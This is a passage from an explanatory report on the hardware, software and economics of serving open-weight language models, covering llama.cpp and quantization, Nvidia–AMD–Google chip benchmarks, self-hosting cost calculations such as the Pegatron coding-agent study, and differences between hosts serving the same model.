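llama.cpp is a portable engine for running models on laptops and phones. The programmer Georgi Gerganov created it in March 2023 by rewriting the code for running Meta's LLaMA in plain C and C++, so that it needed neither PyTorch nor a GPU. It is built on GGML, a library he had begun the previous year for calculating with tables of numbers. GGML has its own kernels for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and its GPU back ends use Nvidia's CUDA, AMD's HIP, Apple's Metal, Huawei's CANN and Vulkan, a graphics standard that many GPUs support.

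llama.cpp also has its own file format, GGUF, introduced in August 2023. A GGUF file begins with a short identifying header and then lists the facts the engine needs, such as the model's design, the longest text it accepts and its vocabulary of tokens. After that comes an index with the name, shape and number format of each table of weights, followed by the weights themselves. Users therefore download one file instead of a folder of weights, settings and code. If the file is too big for a computer's graphics card, llama.cpp can put some layers there and leave the rest in main memory, where the processor handles them more slowly. Many people use the engine without knowing it, through applications such as Ollama and LM Studio.

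Because llama.cpp doesn't use PyTorch, someone has to rewrite each new model design for it. This may happen within days for a popular model but can take much longer for an unusual one.

Apple offers an open-source library, MLX, for running models on its own computers. The processor and GPU in recent Macs share one pool of memory, so MLX can run a large model on the GPU without copying its weights into separate graphics memory. Models can also run inside a web page. WebLLM uses the GPU through WebGPU, a standard built into browsers, while wllama packages llama.cpp in a form that browsers can run. Both must download the weights first, so they suit only small models.

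### Storing weights in fewer bits

Small computers can run useful models largely because of quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Suppose four neighbouring weights are 0.31, −0.80, 0.04 and 0.52. Four bits can represent 16 values, for example the whole numbers from −8 to 7. A simple method divides the largest weight, ignoring its sign, by 8 to get a scale of 0.1. It then divides each weight by the scale, rounds, and stores 3, −8, 0 and 5. To use the weights, the engine multiplies by 0.1 and gets 0.3, −0.8, 0.0 and 0.5. The third weight is now zero, and the others are close to their original values. With 8 bits there are 256 values, so the scale shrinks to 0.00625, and the third weight comes back as 0.0375.

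One unusually large weight can make the other weights that share its scale less accurate. If the second weight were −8.0, the scale would be 1.0, and both 0.31 and 0.04 would round to zero. llama.cpp's basic 4-bit format limits this error by giving every block of 32 weights its own scale. The 32 weights take 16 bytes and the scale takes two, which makes 4.5 bits per weight.

The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion weights, so at 16 bits it needs 397 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 794 billion bytes, or 794 gigabytes. The table gives the same calculation for a small and a very large model from 2026, leaving out the scales and the key-value cache.

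| Bits per weight | Qwen3.8, 27 billion weights | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 794 GB | 5,600 GB |
| 8 | 27 GB | 397 GB | 2,800 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 198.5 GB | 1,400 GB |

At 4 bits the smallest of these models fits on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. It also runs faster than at 16 bits, because the speed of reading memory limits how quickly it generates tokens. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes per second, and must read every weight for every token, can produce at most two tokens per second at 16 bits and about seven at 4 bits. Kimi K3 needs far more memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that it does not fit on a single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which has at most 1,536 gigabytes.

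The loss of quality from rounding depends on the method. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format, which has finer steps near zero, caused no measurable loss. A well-tuned format of 8-bit whole numbers lowered accuracy by 1% to 3%. Storing the weights in 4 bits, while still calculating in 16, did about as well as the 8-bit whole numbers. These results are reassuring but dated. The models did not reason at length, and a coding agent that works for hours has many more chances to go wrong after one badly rounded step. Nvidia's newest chips also calculate in 4 bits, so they round other values besides the weights. Ibarra and colleagues write that serving models this way lowers quality compared with 8 bits, but they do not say by how much.

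Some developers avoid most of the loss by training the model to tolerate rounding. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to work with 4-bit weights and published most of its weights in that form, so a host can use them with no loss compared with the official release. When a host compresses a 16-bit release itself, customers may get a slightly different model from the one the developer tested.

### Comparing chips on the same model

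Differences in bit format can also distort comparisons between chips. At a conference in March 2026, Nvidia showed its GB300 system producing 50 times as many tokens per watt as its previous generation, but the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and speculative decoding while the older chips used 8-bit numbers. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) responded that its MI355X chip often matched or exceeded the GB300 when both ran in the same mode. AMD has as much interest in the result as Nvidia, but it is right to object to comparing chips that run in different modes.

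MLPerf Inference, the industry's long-standing benchmark, is of limited use for comparing hardware. MLCommons, which runs it, published version 6.0 on 1 April 2026. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia, AMD and Intel submitted different systems, models and scenarios, so their results are only partly comparable. Companies also choose which tests to enter. Only Nvidia submitted results for every model, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced model in the set, and Google did not submit Ironwood, its current TPU.

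The InferenceX benchmark, which SemiAnalysis called InferenceMAX until early 2026, gives vendors less control. SemiAnalysis runs it on more than 1,000 chips, mostly with the settings that vLLM and SGLang publish for ordinary customers. The benchmark covers different numbers of simultaneous users and compares each system's speed with an estimate of what the system costs to own and run. Every run includes an accuracy check, and anyone can inspect the code, logs and results. The August 2026 edition added AgentX, which replays coding-agent sessions. SemiAnalysis based it on 393 sessions from its own staff, replacing the text but keeping the pattern of overlap between each request and earlier ones.

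Quilici and colleagues compare AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's chips on several models. Two of the results below involve ATOM, AMD's own serving engine.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | MI355X with SGLang matched Nvidia's B200 with vLLM on performance per dollar until 21 August, when improvements to vLLM put the B200 ahead |
| Kimi K3 | For answers that took 40 to 60 seconds, MI355X with ATOM gave more per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 rack with vLLM |
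| Qwen3.5 | With SGLang on both, Nvidia performed over 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user |
| GLM 5.3 | With SGLang on both, Nvidia was up to 5 times cheaper at 150 tokens per second per user; with ATOM, AMD was cheaper than GB300 on part of the range |

The ratios of 5 and 20 are for high speeds per user, where AMD's software is weakest, and a system near the end of its range can look very poor at a speed its owner would never choose. Still, the GLM gap is so large that SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* calculates Nvidia would be cheaper at that speed even if AMD gave its chips away, because the host would still have to pay for power and space. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) found AMD ahead on two of three models, with median output 1.30 times the B200's on gpt-oss-120b and 1.27 times on Qwen3-Next-80B. Nvidia led by 17% on Kimi K2.6. The two firms tested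 different models and workloads, and SemiAnalysis' coding sessions have very long prompts and heavy cache reuse, which test more of the software.

In a September 2026 preview, Google's Ironwood served Qwen3.5 in 8-bit form for about $0.181 per million tokens, against $0.222 for Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 for the newer B300. The test used about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, at 100 tokens per second per user. It left out two methods that help Nvidia, speculative decoding and separate machines for prefill and decode. Nvidia still leads in 4-bit form because Ironwood cannot calculate in 4 bits, but Ibarra and colleagues expect this to change with Google's TPUv8i, which can. The result covers one model and unpublished software, but it shows that a chip without CUDA can be cheaper for serving open-weight models after enough tuning.

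### What fails in practice

Most of AMD's trouble in these tests came from missing or poorly tuned software. The MI355X ran Kimi K3 with vLLM on release day as long as prompts were short and users sent one message at a time, so trying a few sample questions would not have revealed a problem. On long sessions the kernels failed, and Quilici and colleagues judge the combination "completely unusable" for realistic work during the first week.

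Until version 7.14, ROCm also had no function for moving many pieces of the key-value cache between the GPU and the server's ordinary memory in one batch, so vLLM copied them one at a time. None of AMD's best results for the MiniMax M3 model used this kind of offloading, while all of Nvidia's above 20 simultaneous sessions did. vLLM can also split one long conversation across several chips, but its support list marks this method as unavailable on every AMD back end.

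Faults can make answers wrong as well as slow. SGLang's developers fixed an AMD-specific bug that a speed test alone would not have caught, in which the engine could reuse a cache slot while a request still needed its old contents.

Nvidia customers run into similar problems. Nvidia's B200 did badly on Kimi K3 at first because vLLM could not combine speculative decoding with the method for splitting the model between servers. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, still struggle with K3. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes this mainly to a lack of engineering attention, since nobody had written the tuned kernels that Hopper needs for the model. Customers with Nvidia chips that are a few years old therefore cannot count on support for a new model.

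Software changes can quickly make the same chip much faster. Between February and May 2026, three kernel updates and a new way of splitting the model raised the MI355X's peak output on Qwen3.5 from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens per second per chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*. By May, a comparison made in February would have understated the chip's peak output by a factor of almost five.

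AMD's ability to keep up depends on testing. vLLM blocks a code change if certain tests fail, and AMD aimed to have at least 90% as many of these tests for its chips as there are for Nvidia's by a company event in July 2026. Shan, Nishball and Xie report in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (2026) that AMD missed the target after its managers moved test machines to other uses. AMD's next chip, the MI455X, has a different instruction set, so its engineers will have to write and test kernels for both generations. Nvidia's new Rubin chips work much like the previous generation.

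### How far portable software weakens lock-in

Portable engines let a host replace one chip with another behind vLLM without customers changing any code. Supporters argue that this frees buyers from Nvidia, but switching can still raise costs in some cases. A host that moved GLM 5.3 from Nvidia to AMD and kept SGLang could pay several times as much per token for fast answers.

Many of AMD's best results depend on ATOM, which most AI laboratories do not want to use in production because it lacks many features, Quilici and colleagues report. They urge AMD to move its improvements into vLLM and SGLang, where customers could use them without committing to another vendor's engine. Nvidia also has its own engine, TensorRT-LLM, but vLLM ran MiniMax M3 nearly as well on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia's customers lost little performance by choosing vLLM.

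The largest closed developers have moved furthest from Nvidia, mainly by using private software. According to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), most of the training and inference for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Google's Gemini 3 ran on Google's and Amazon's chips. Anthropic has since announced plans for two gigawatts of AMD chips. Its head of compute, Tom Brown, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's private serving software running on them. If coding agents can do this for other companies, writing kernels may become easy enough to shrink Nvidia's lead. But after a model is running, much work remains to make it run efficiently, and Anthropic can afford specialists whom a small host cannot.

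A model's design can also tie it to particular chips, and no serving engine can remove that lock-in. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that Nvidia's advantage comes from designing models, kernels and chips together, and was never really about CUDA. He says DeepSeek shaped the experts in its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and TPUs struggle to run it as a result. Patel probably understates CUDA's contribution, since one missing ROCm function was enough to slow AMD's cache. But his argument explains why portability to Huawei's chips would matter more if Chinese developers began to design models for them.

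### Who maintains the engines

These engines are free to use. vLLM's Apache 2.0 licence and llama.cpp's MIT licence let anyone copy, change and sell the software. vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley, which contributed it to the Linux Foundation in 2024, and the PyTorch Foundation has hosted it since 2025. In January 2026 vLLM's creators launched Inferact, a company built around the engine, with $150 million from investors. RadixArk is a similar company built around SGLang. Engineers from Nvidia and AMD also work on both engines, as do engineers from Red Hat on vLLM and from Meta on SGLang.

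Chipmakers are useful contributors because they know their hardware and can pay for the work, but their engineers can also improve a public engine for their own chips first. The improvement that put the B200 ahead of AMD on DeepSeek V4 Pro in August came from Inferact and Nvidia. Investors in Inferact and RadixArk may eventually want some improvements kept for paying customers. The licences would allow this, but they guarantee that everything already published stays available.

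If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it would employ the core team of llama.cpp, the engine best known for running models without Nvidia hardware. The team joined Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish and download open-weight models, in February 2026, and Nvidia agreed to buy the company on 3 September. According to Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face*, Nvidia's filing lists about $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to $1 billion to retain staff. The deal needs regulators' approval, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027.

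Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. The site has more than three million models and 18 million developers (The Indian Express, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026). According to Alliancy's *L'open source peut-il rester souverain sous la coupe de Nvidia ?*, Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in late 2025 because it feared that such a powerful investor could sway its decisions.

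The journalist Tobias Mann, whose argument Diario TI summarises, thinks Nvidia could keep Huang's promise and still favour itself. It could give its own chips better documentation, earlier support for new models, more prominent pages or subsidised computing time. Such help would matter most in the weeks after a model's release, which is when AMD's kernels for K3 were failing. US Justice Department officials have raised a similar concern, asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Reuters reporting in Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. The questions may not lead to a lawsuit.

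Nvidia also has a reason to support open-weight models, since every new host of one needs chips. In a filing quoted by Alliancy, Nvidia warns that other companies are lobbying for laws that would restrict open models. Because of this interest, Nvidia is unlikely to close the site, but it could still favor its own chips over AMD's. If it neglected other hardware, anyone could take llama.cpp's code and continue the project separately. They would then have to find people to write kernels for each new chip and add each new model design, work that Hugging Face now pays for.

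## What a token costs on each route

A company can download an open-weight model and a serving engine for free, so if it runs its own model, it pays mostly for chips and the staff who maintain them. Those costs accrue by the hour, whether or not requests arrive, while an API customer pays by the token and owes nothing when it sends no requests. To compare the two, the company has to convert its hourly cost into a cost per token, which depends mostly on how busy its machines are.

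### From an hourly cost to a cost per token

The basic calculation is short:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full speed × utilisation)

Suppose a company rents a machine for $24 an hour that can generate 10,000 tokens per second when its batches are full. That is 36 million tokens an hour, so at full use a million tokens cost 24 ÷ 36, or $0.67. At 10% utilisation the machine generates 3.6 million tokens an hour for the same rent, so a million tokens cost $6.67. If an outside host sells the same model for $2 per million tokens, the company must generate 12 million tokens an hour to match that price, a third of the machine's capacity.

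A machine that serves office staff eight hours a day, five days a week, is in use for only 40 of the week's 168 hours. Even if it ran at full speed throughout those hours, its utilisation would be 24%, short of the third needed to beat the API, and a million tokens would cost $2.80. To reach a third, the company would have to run other work on the machine at night, such as summarising documents in bulk.

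Staff and spare machines raise the break-even point further. If an engineer's time adds $12 an hour, averaged around the clock (about $8,800 a month), the hourly cost becomes $36 and the break-even point rises to 50% of one machine's capacity. A second machine, kept running in case the first fails, brings the cost to $60 an hour. The company then needs 30 million tokens an hour, or 83% of one machine's capacity, to break even.

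Discarded answers also cost money. If users throw away a fifth of the answers, each useful token costs a quarter more. API customers pay for them too, so discarded answers change the comparison only when one model fails more often than the other.

### DeepSeek's account of its own costs

Figures DeepSeek disclosed for one day of its service in early 2025 allow the same calculation for a large host. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*, the company assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each H800 chip, or $16 an hour for an eight-chip server. It used an average of 226.75 servers, so the day's rent was $87,072.

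At the speeds DeepSeek published for each server, $16 an hour comes to about $0.06 per million input tokens, including cached ones, and $0.30 per million output tokens. Multiplying these costs by the day's 608 billion input and 168 billion output tokens gives almost exactly the whole bill, so the speeds must be averages over all the hours that servers spent on the service, including slow periods. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, which helps explain why hosts charge several times more for them.

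DeepSeek then calculated that it would have earned $562,027 by charging its R1 price for every token. The theoretical profit was 545% of cost, or about 85% of revenue, which is how companies usually state a margin. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower", according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. It charged less for its V3 model than for R1, gave discounts at night, and let people use its website and app for free.

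The $87,072 cost is also incomplete, because it is the number of servers multiplied by their rent and leaves out staff, research and training. DeepSeek needed about 15% of the theoretical revenue to cover the rent, so it may well have covered it. Whether the company as a whole made money depends on figures it did not publish.

### What hosts charge

List prices in 2026 still differ widely between open and closed models. The table gives prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Pricing* (early October), DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* (September) and a July comparison in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026).

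| Model | Weights | Input | Input from cache | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | $5.00 | not given | $30.00 | Peng and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak hours | Open | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | DeepSeek |
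| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | Open | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | DeepSeek |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | not given | $4.40 | Peng and colleagues |
| MiniMax M3 | Open | $0.30 | not given | $1.20 | Peng and colleagues |

GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 are reasonable to compare because Artificial Analysis scored them 55 and 51 on its index in July. GPT-5.5 cost 3.6 times as much as GLM-5.2 per input token and 6.8 times as much per output token. Large customers may pay less than list price, since Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case.

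Providers offer several of the discounts to fill idle machines. DeepSeek halves its prices outside peak hours, and Anthropic takes 50% off requests that can wait. The price page *DeepSeek V4 Flash* from Doubleword, an outside host, listed the model's output in April at $0.18 per million tokens for an immediate answer and $0.09 for one within 24 hours. Customers who want speed pay more. Anthropic's Fast Mode costs twice the standard rate on Opus 5.5, down from the 6 to 12 times reported for earlier versions.

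API prices can also rise. In early June DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, and by September it charged $3.96 at peak. Counting output alone, the $24 machine in the example above would have needed to run at 77% of capacity to match the June price but only 17% to match the September one. Customers of an open-weight model can look for another host. Doubleword's April price for V4 Flash was about a third below DeepSeek's June price for the same model. A company that buys servers because API prices are high is relying on those prices staying high for the life of the hardware.

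### A database on one graphics card

Self-hosting is most attractive when a small model can do the job. Glenn and Samuel (2026) tested this at the American bank Capital One in *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models*. Some database systems let users query a language model during a search, for example to find every customer complaint that describes an engine fault. The model may have to read thousands of rows, and an API charges for each one.

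Glenn and Samuel ran a benchmark of 55 such searches over text, images and sound recordings. Their system, BlendSQL, used Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model from Google, on a single Nvidia gaming card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Five runs of the whole benchmark cost $0.58, or a little over three hours' rent at $0.18 an hour. Four other database systems, all calling Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash, cost an average of $226.64.

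The local system did at least as well on 57% of the searches. It was slightly ahead on text but weaker on images and recordings. On a collection about cars, which included sound recordings, it scored 0.53 against 0.67, and in one search it identified no recordings of a damaged car.

Much of the 390-fold difference in cost comes from the software around the model. BlendSQL stops reading rows once it has enough matches and queries the model only once for repeated values, while some of the rival systems lacked these features. Both features reduce the number of tokens, so they would save money with an API too. Other improvements save money only on rented or owned hardware. When Glenn and Samuel raised the number of requests the card handled at once from eight to 128, the average search in a collection of film reviews took 8.3 seconds instead of 17.2. The cost fell by about half because the model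 processed essentially the same text in about half the time. An API customer would have received the answers sooner but paid the same.

Glenn and Samuel count only the hours the card was working, but even renting it for a whole month would cost about $131, less than the $226.64. Buying it makes sense only for a larger job. They price the card and a processor at $1,467, without the rest of the computer, so a buyer would need to repeat the five-run benchmark about seven times to save money. Buying these parts was cheaper for a bigger test that would have cost about $2,988 with one rival system and Gemini.

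### Coding agents and the cost of a finished task

The Capital One result depends on a small model being good enough. On harder work, a cheaper model may need more attempts, and someone has to check them. A better measure is:

cost per finished task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a closed model costs $1.00 in tokens per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while an open one costs $0.40 and succeeds 50% of the time. The open model's tokens then cost less per finished task, $0.80 against $1.11. But if checking each attempt takes $3 of an engineer's time, the total per finished task is $6.80 for the open model and $4.44 for the closed one.

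Peng and colleagues measured something close to this at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. One developer worked on the same company software for two 28-day periods. From 11 May to 7 June 2026, he used Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 through Anthropic's API, with the coding agent Claude Code. From 8 June to 5 July, he used GLM-5.1, then GLM-5.2, on Pegatron's own chips, with an open-source agent called Opencode. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and fit on four Nvidia chips because each weight was stored in about 4 bits.

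The developer's Claude bill came to $8,785, an average of $0.57 per million tokens. Claude Code resends the whole session with each request, which brought the total to 15.3 billion tokens. Anthropic charged 99.3% of the input at the cache rate. Without that discount, the same tokens would have cost $77,059.

Peng and colleagues priced the four local chips at $16 an hour. Reserving them day and night for one developer would cost $10,752, or $11.87 per million tokens. If the company shared the chips and charged him for a 160-hour working month, the cost would be $2,560, or $2.83 per million. Claude was cheaper per token in both cases, but its total bill was higher than the shared cost because it processed 17 times as many tokens. The developer added a similar amount of code in each period.

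The local model, GLM, left more to repair than Claude. Peng and colleagues counted the commits (saved sets of changes) whose descriptions contained words such as "fix" or "bug". These made up 75% of all commits with GLM and 46% with Claude. After allowing for the size of the change, the odds that a commit was a repair were 3.6 times as high with GLM. But the developer was also the first author and knew what he was testing, and the agent software, the number format and the order of the periods all differed. The study therefore can't show how much of the extra repair work came from the model itself, though it does describe the package that a company would install.

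To combine the two costs, Peng and colleagues allowed 15 minutes of a $35-an-hour engineer's time for each repair and added $893 for running the chips. The totals for 28 days were:

| Arrangement | Computing and operations | Repair work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through the API | $8,785 | $989 | $9,774 |
| GLM on shared chips | $3,453 | $2,406 | $5,859 |
| GLM on reserved chips | $11,645 | $2,406 | $14,051 |

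Sharing saves 40% only if colleagues use and pay for the hours not assigned to the developer. His 160-hour share is set by an accounting rule. At the roughly 185 tokens per second that the chips delivered, writing his 5 million output tokens would take less than eight hours, though reading his prompts would add to this. Peng and colleagues calculate that the saving disappears once his share exceeds about 405 of the period's 672 hours.

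Labour costs could also reverse the ranking. GLM's computing was $5,332 cheaper, but it required 40.5 more hours of repair work, so the two routes would cost the same if an engineer's time cost about $132 an hour. That is nearly four times the study's Taiwanese rate of $35, but plausible for a senior engineer in an expensive American city. At $35 an hour, the saving would disappear if each repair took 56 minutes.

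The study's prices are already out of date. Peng and colleagues note that a discount of about 45% on the Claude bill would eliminate the saving from shared chips. The October list prices for Opus 5.5 cut the charge for cached input from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. At those prices, the developer's Claude usage would cost about $3,990, 55% less. With repairs included, Claude would be about $880 cheaper than GLM on shared chips. A newer open model might need fewer repairs, which could change the comparison again.

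A company that pays another to run an open-weight model has no idle chips of its own. At DeepSeek's September peak prices for V4 Pro, the tokens that Claude processed would cost about $890, compared with $3,453 for the shared chips and their upkeep. V4 Pro would not use exactly the same number of tokens and might need more repairs than Claude. The company would also have to send its code to an outside provider, which Pegatron avoided by using its own chips.

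Some companies might send only the hardest work to the closed model. Peng and colleagues simulated this by applying each model's repair rates to all 613 commits. Using GLM for everything saved 35% compared with using Claude for everything. Giving Claude the largest changes reduced the saving to 26% and lowered the overall repair rate from 73% to 65%, compared with 49% for Claude alone. Every mixture they tried saved money but lowered quality relative to Claude alone, because GLM needed more repairs even on small changes.

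### Why customers still pay more

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts through one API, used closed models more than open ones, even though open models were much cheaper. Between May and September 2025, open models handled about 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter and brought in 4% of the revenue. Weighted by use, they cost about 16% as much as closed models and reached about 90% of their score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Competition among hosts helps keep open models' prices low. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

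Nagle and Yue then identified closed models that cost more and scored lower than an available open one, and calculated that switching would have saved OpenRouter customers $104 million to $146 million in 2025. When they extrapolated to the whole market, their preferred estimate of the savings was $24.8 billion, about 70% of what customers spent.

That figure is too uncertain to treat as money wasted. OpenRouter carried just under 1% of the market, and its users can switch models more easily than most. Nagle and Yue argue that this makes their estimate conservative, since customers elsewhere probably use open models even less. But OpenRouter's data leave out models that companies run on their own machines, and the calculation uses prices and test scores to decide whether two models are interchangeable. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that switching costs, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign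 models could explain users' choices, and that they cannot separate these causes.

The Pegatron results suggest another explanation. GLM-5.2 was only five points behind Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, yet the developer had to make far more repairs when using it. Customers who see such a difference are paying for something the test scores don't measure. Comparisons of standard input prices also leave out cache discounts, which cut the Pegatron developer's Claude bill by 89%. Open-weight hosts discount cached text too, DeepSeek by a factor of 30, so the price gap may remain, but its size for coding agents is uncertain.

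Open-weight use on OpenRouter has since grown. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025) found that its share was still 22% to 25% in December, after a brief rise to 35% in the middle of the year. He concluded that even very large price differences did not shift all demand to the cheaper models. In mid-2026, Tunguz (2026) reported that open-weight models had handled 69.1% of the tokens in one week, counting only traffic that OpenRouter attributes to named models. He cautions that OpenRouter is only part of the AI economy.

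If open models still cost 16% as much per token as closed ones, a 69% share of tokens would bring in only about 26% of the revenue. That would still be six times their revenue share in 2025, and it fits a market where many developers now send large volumes of routine work to open models and use closed ones for the rest.

### The largest models and scarce capacity

The strongest open-weight models are the hardest to host cheaply. Kimi K3 is too big for a single eight-chip B200 server, so a company would need at least two. At the $4 per chip-hour that Peng and colleagues used, two servers would cost $64 an hour, or about $47,000 a month, even with no traffic. To match an API price of $2 per million tokens, they would have to generate almost 8,900 tokens per second continuously. B200 chips can also be too slow. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size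 as K3, cannot reach the comparison's target speed on them. A company with modest traffic would therefore have to use a smaller model or pay a host.

Hosts can run short of chips as well. Moonshot stopped taking subscriptions when demand for K3 exceeded its capacity. Because the weights are public, customers can switch to another host if one has enough suitable servers free. A company that already runs the model on its own machines does not need a host, but it pays for those machines even when they are idle.

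## Whether a hosted model is the one that was tested

A hosted open-weight model may not match its published scores, though customers who choose a host by price usually assume it will. Occasionally the host serves a different model altogether. More often it runs the right weights with different settings or faulty software.

### Same weights, different answers

A host may store the weights in fewer bits than the developer did. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found that hosts on OpenRouter declared between 4 and 16 bits, and some gave no figure. A host may also accept less text than the model can read, so a contract that one host processes whole may be too long for another.

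Hosts also differ in how they pick each token. The model gives every candidate token a score, z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(z/T) ÷ the sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens

A setting called temperature (T) affects how predictable a model's answers are, and lower values make them more predictable. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 67% at T = 1 and 87% at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score. Another setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens. When users reported odd test scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot traced many of them to wrong values for these settings. Some models also let the host turn reasoning on or off. Parikh tested 15 endpoints (a model as offered by one host) for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Eleven reasoned on nearly every request, one on 38% of requests, and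 three on none.

Formatting errors can do more damage. Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, but the model takes one continuous text as input. A chat template, published with the weights, joins the messages and adds the markers used in training. If the model's output includes a tool call, which is a request to use an outside program such as a search engine, a parser has to find it.

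vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and sent it a standard set of 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on this test, but vLLM produced 218. vLLM was leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model carried on the user's text instead of replying. It also turned empty messages into lists, which the template printed into the prompt as code. Finally, the parser expected labels such as "functions.search:2" and threw away any call that the model had labelled "search:2".

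Fixing the template brought the number of valid calls to about 1,000, but 318 attempts still failed, partly because the model tried to use tools that were not in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, but vLLM had no such component.

Even two identical requests to one host can get different answers, because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 then leaves 0, but 1,000 − 1,000 + 4 gives 4. The number of requests in a batch affects how a GPU carries out its sums, and that number changes with other customers' traffic. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and it then continues the answer from a different word. Parikh cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab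 in which Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, gave 80 different answers to 1,000 copies of one request.

### How much hosts differ

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied records from October to December 2025 at AI Ping, a Chinese service that passes requests to other companies' hosts. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3.1. The study covers 16 groups of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. The researchers collected list prices and context limits, timed live requests, and sent test requests to see which formats and error codes each host used.

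Most list prices were close to the developer's, but speed varied much more, and the developer's own service was not always the fastest. Context limits differed too.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Request format | Of 18 hosts tested, an average of 12.2 per model accepted OpenAI's format and 3.6 accepted Anthropic's |
| Slow responses | Under 0.3% at some hosts with more than a million calls, and nearly 5% at some with less traffic |
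| Cost of about 1.5 million Qwen3-32B requests | 7,355 yuan at the official price, 4,577 yuan when AI Ping chose the host |
| Speed of DeepSeek-V3.2, about one million requests | About 90% more tokens per second when AI Ping chose the host |

When a request failed, some hosts still returned the code for success, with an empty reply or one containing an error message, so a customer's program could not easily detect that it should try again.

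The speed and cost results come from a company that sells the kind of routing the results favour. Li and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, but they do not publish the threshold for a "slow" response, so outsiders cannot check those percentages. They also did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good, which matters most to a customer about to switch.

*Token Arena* (2026) compared quality across 19 endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The best and worst were 4.8 points apart on a combined score and 9.5 points apart on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so 9.5 points is about three of them, and chance could explain much of that gap unless each host answered the set many times. The slowest responses took up to 2.9 times as long at one endpoint as at another.

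### Testing whether two services match

A customer who suspects a host could compare test scores, but a small change in the model may not show up in them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves. The tester collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the weights and another from the host, using the same prompts and settings. If both run the same model, an answer from the host should resemble a trusted answer about as much as two trusted answers resemble each other. The test measures this with:

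distance = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the host's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

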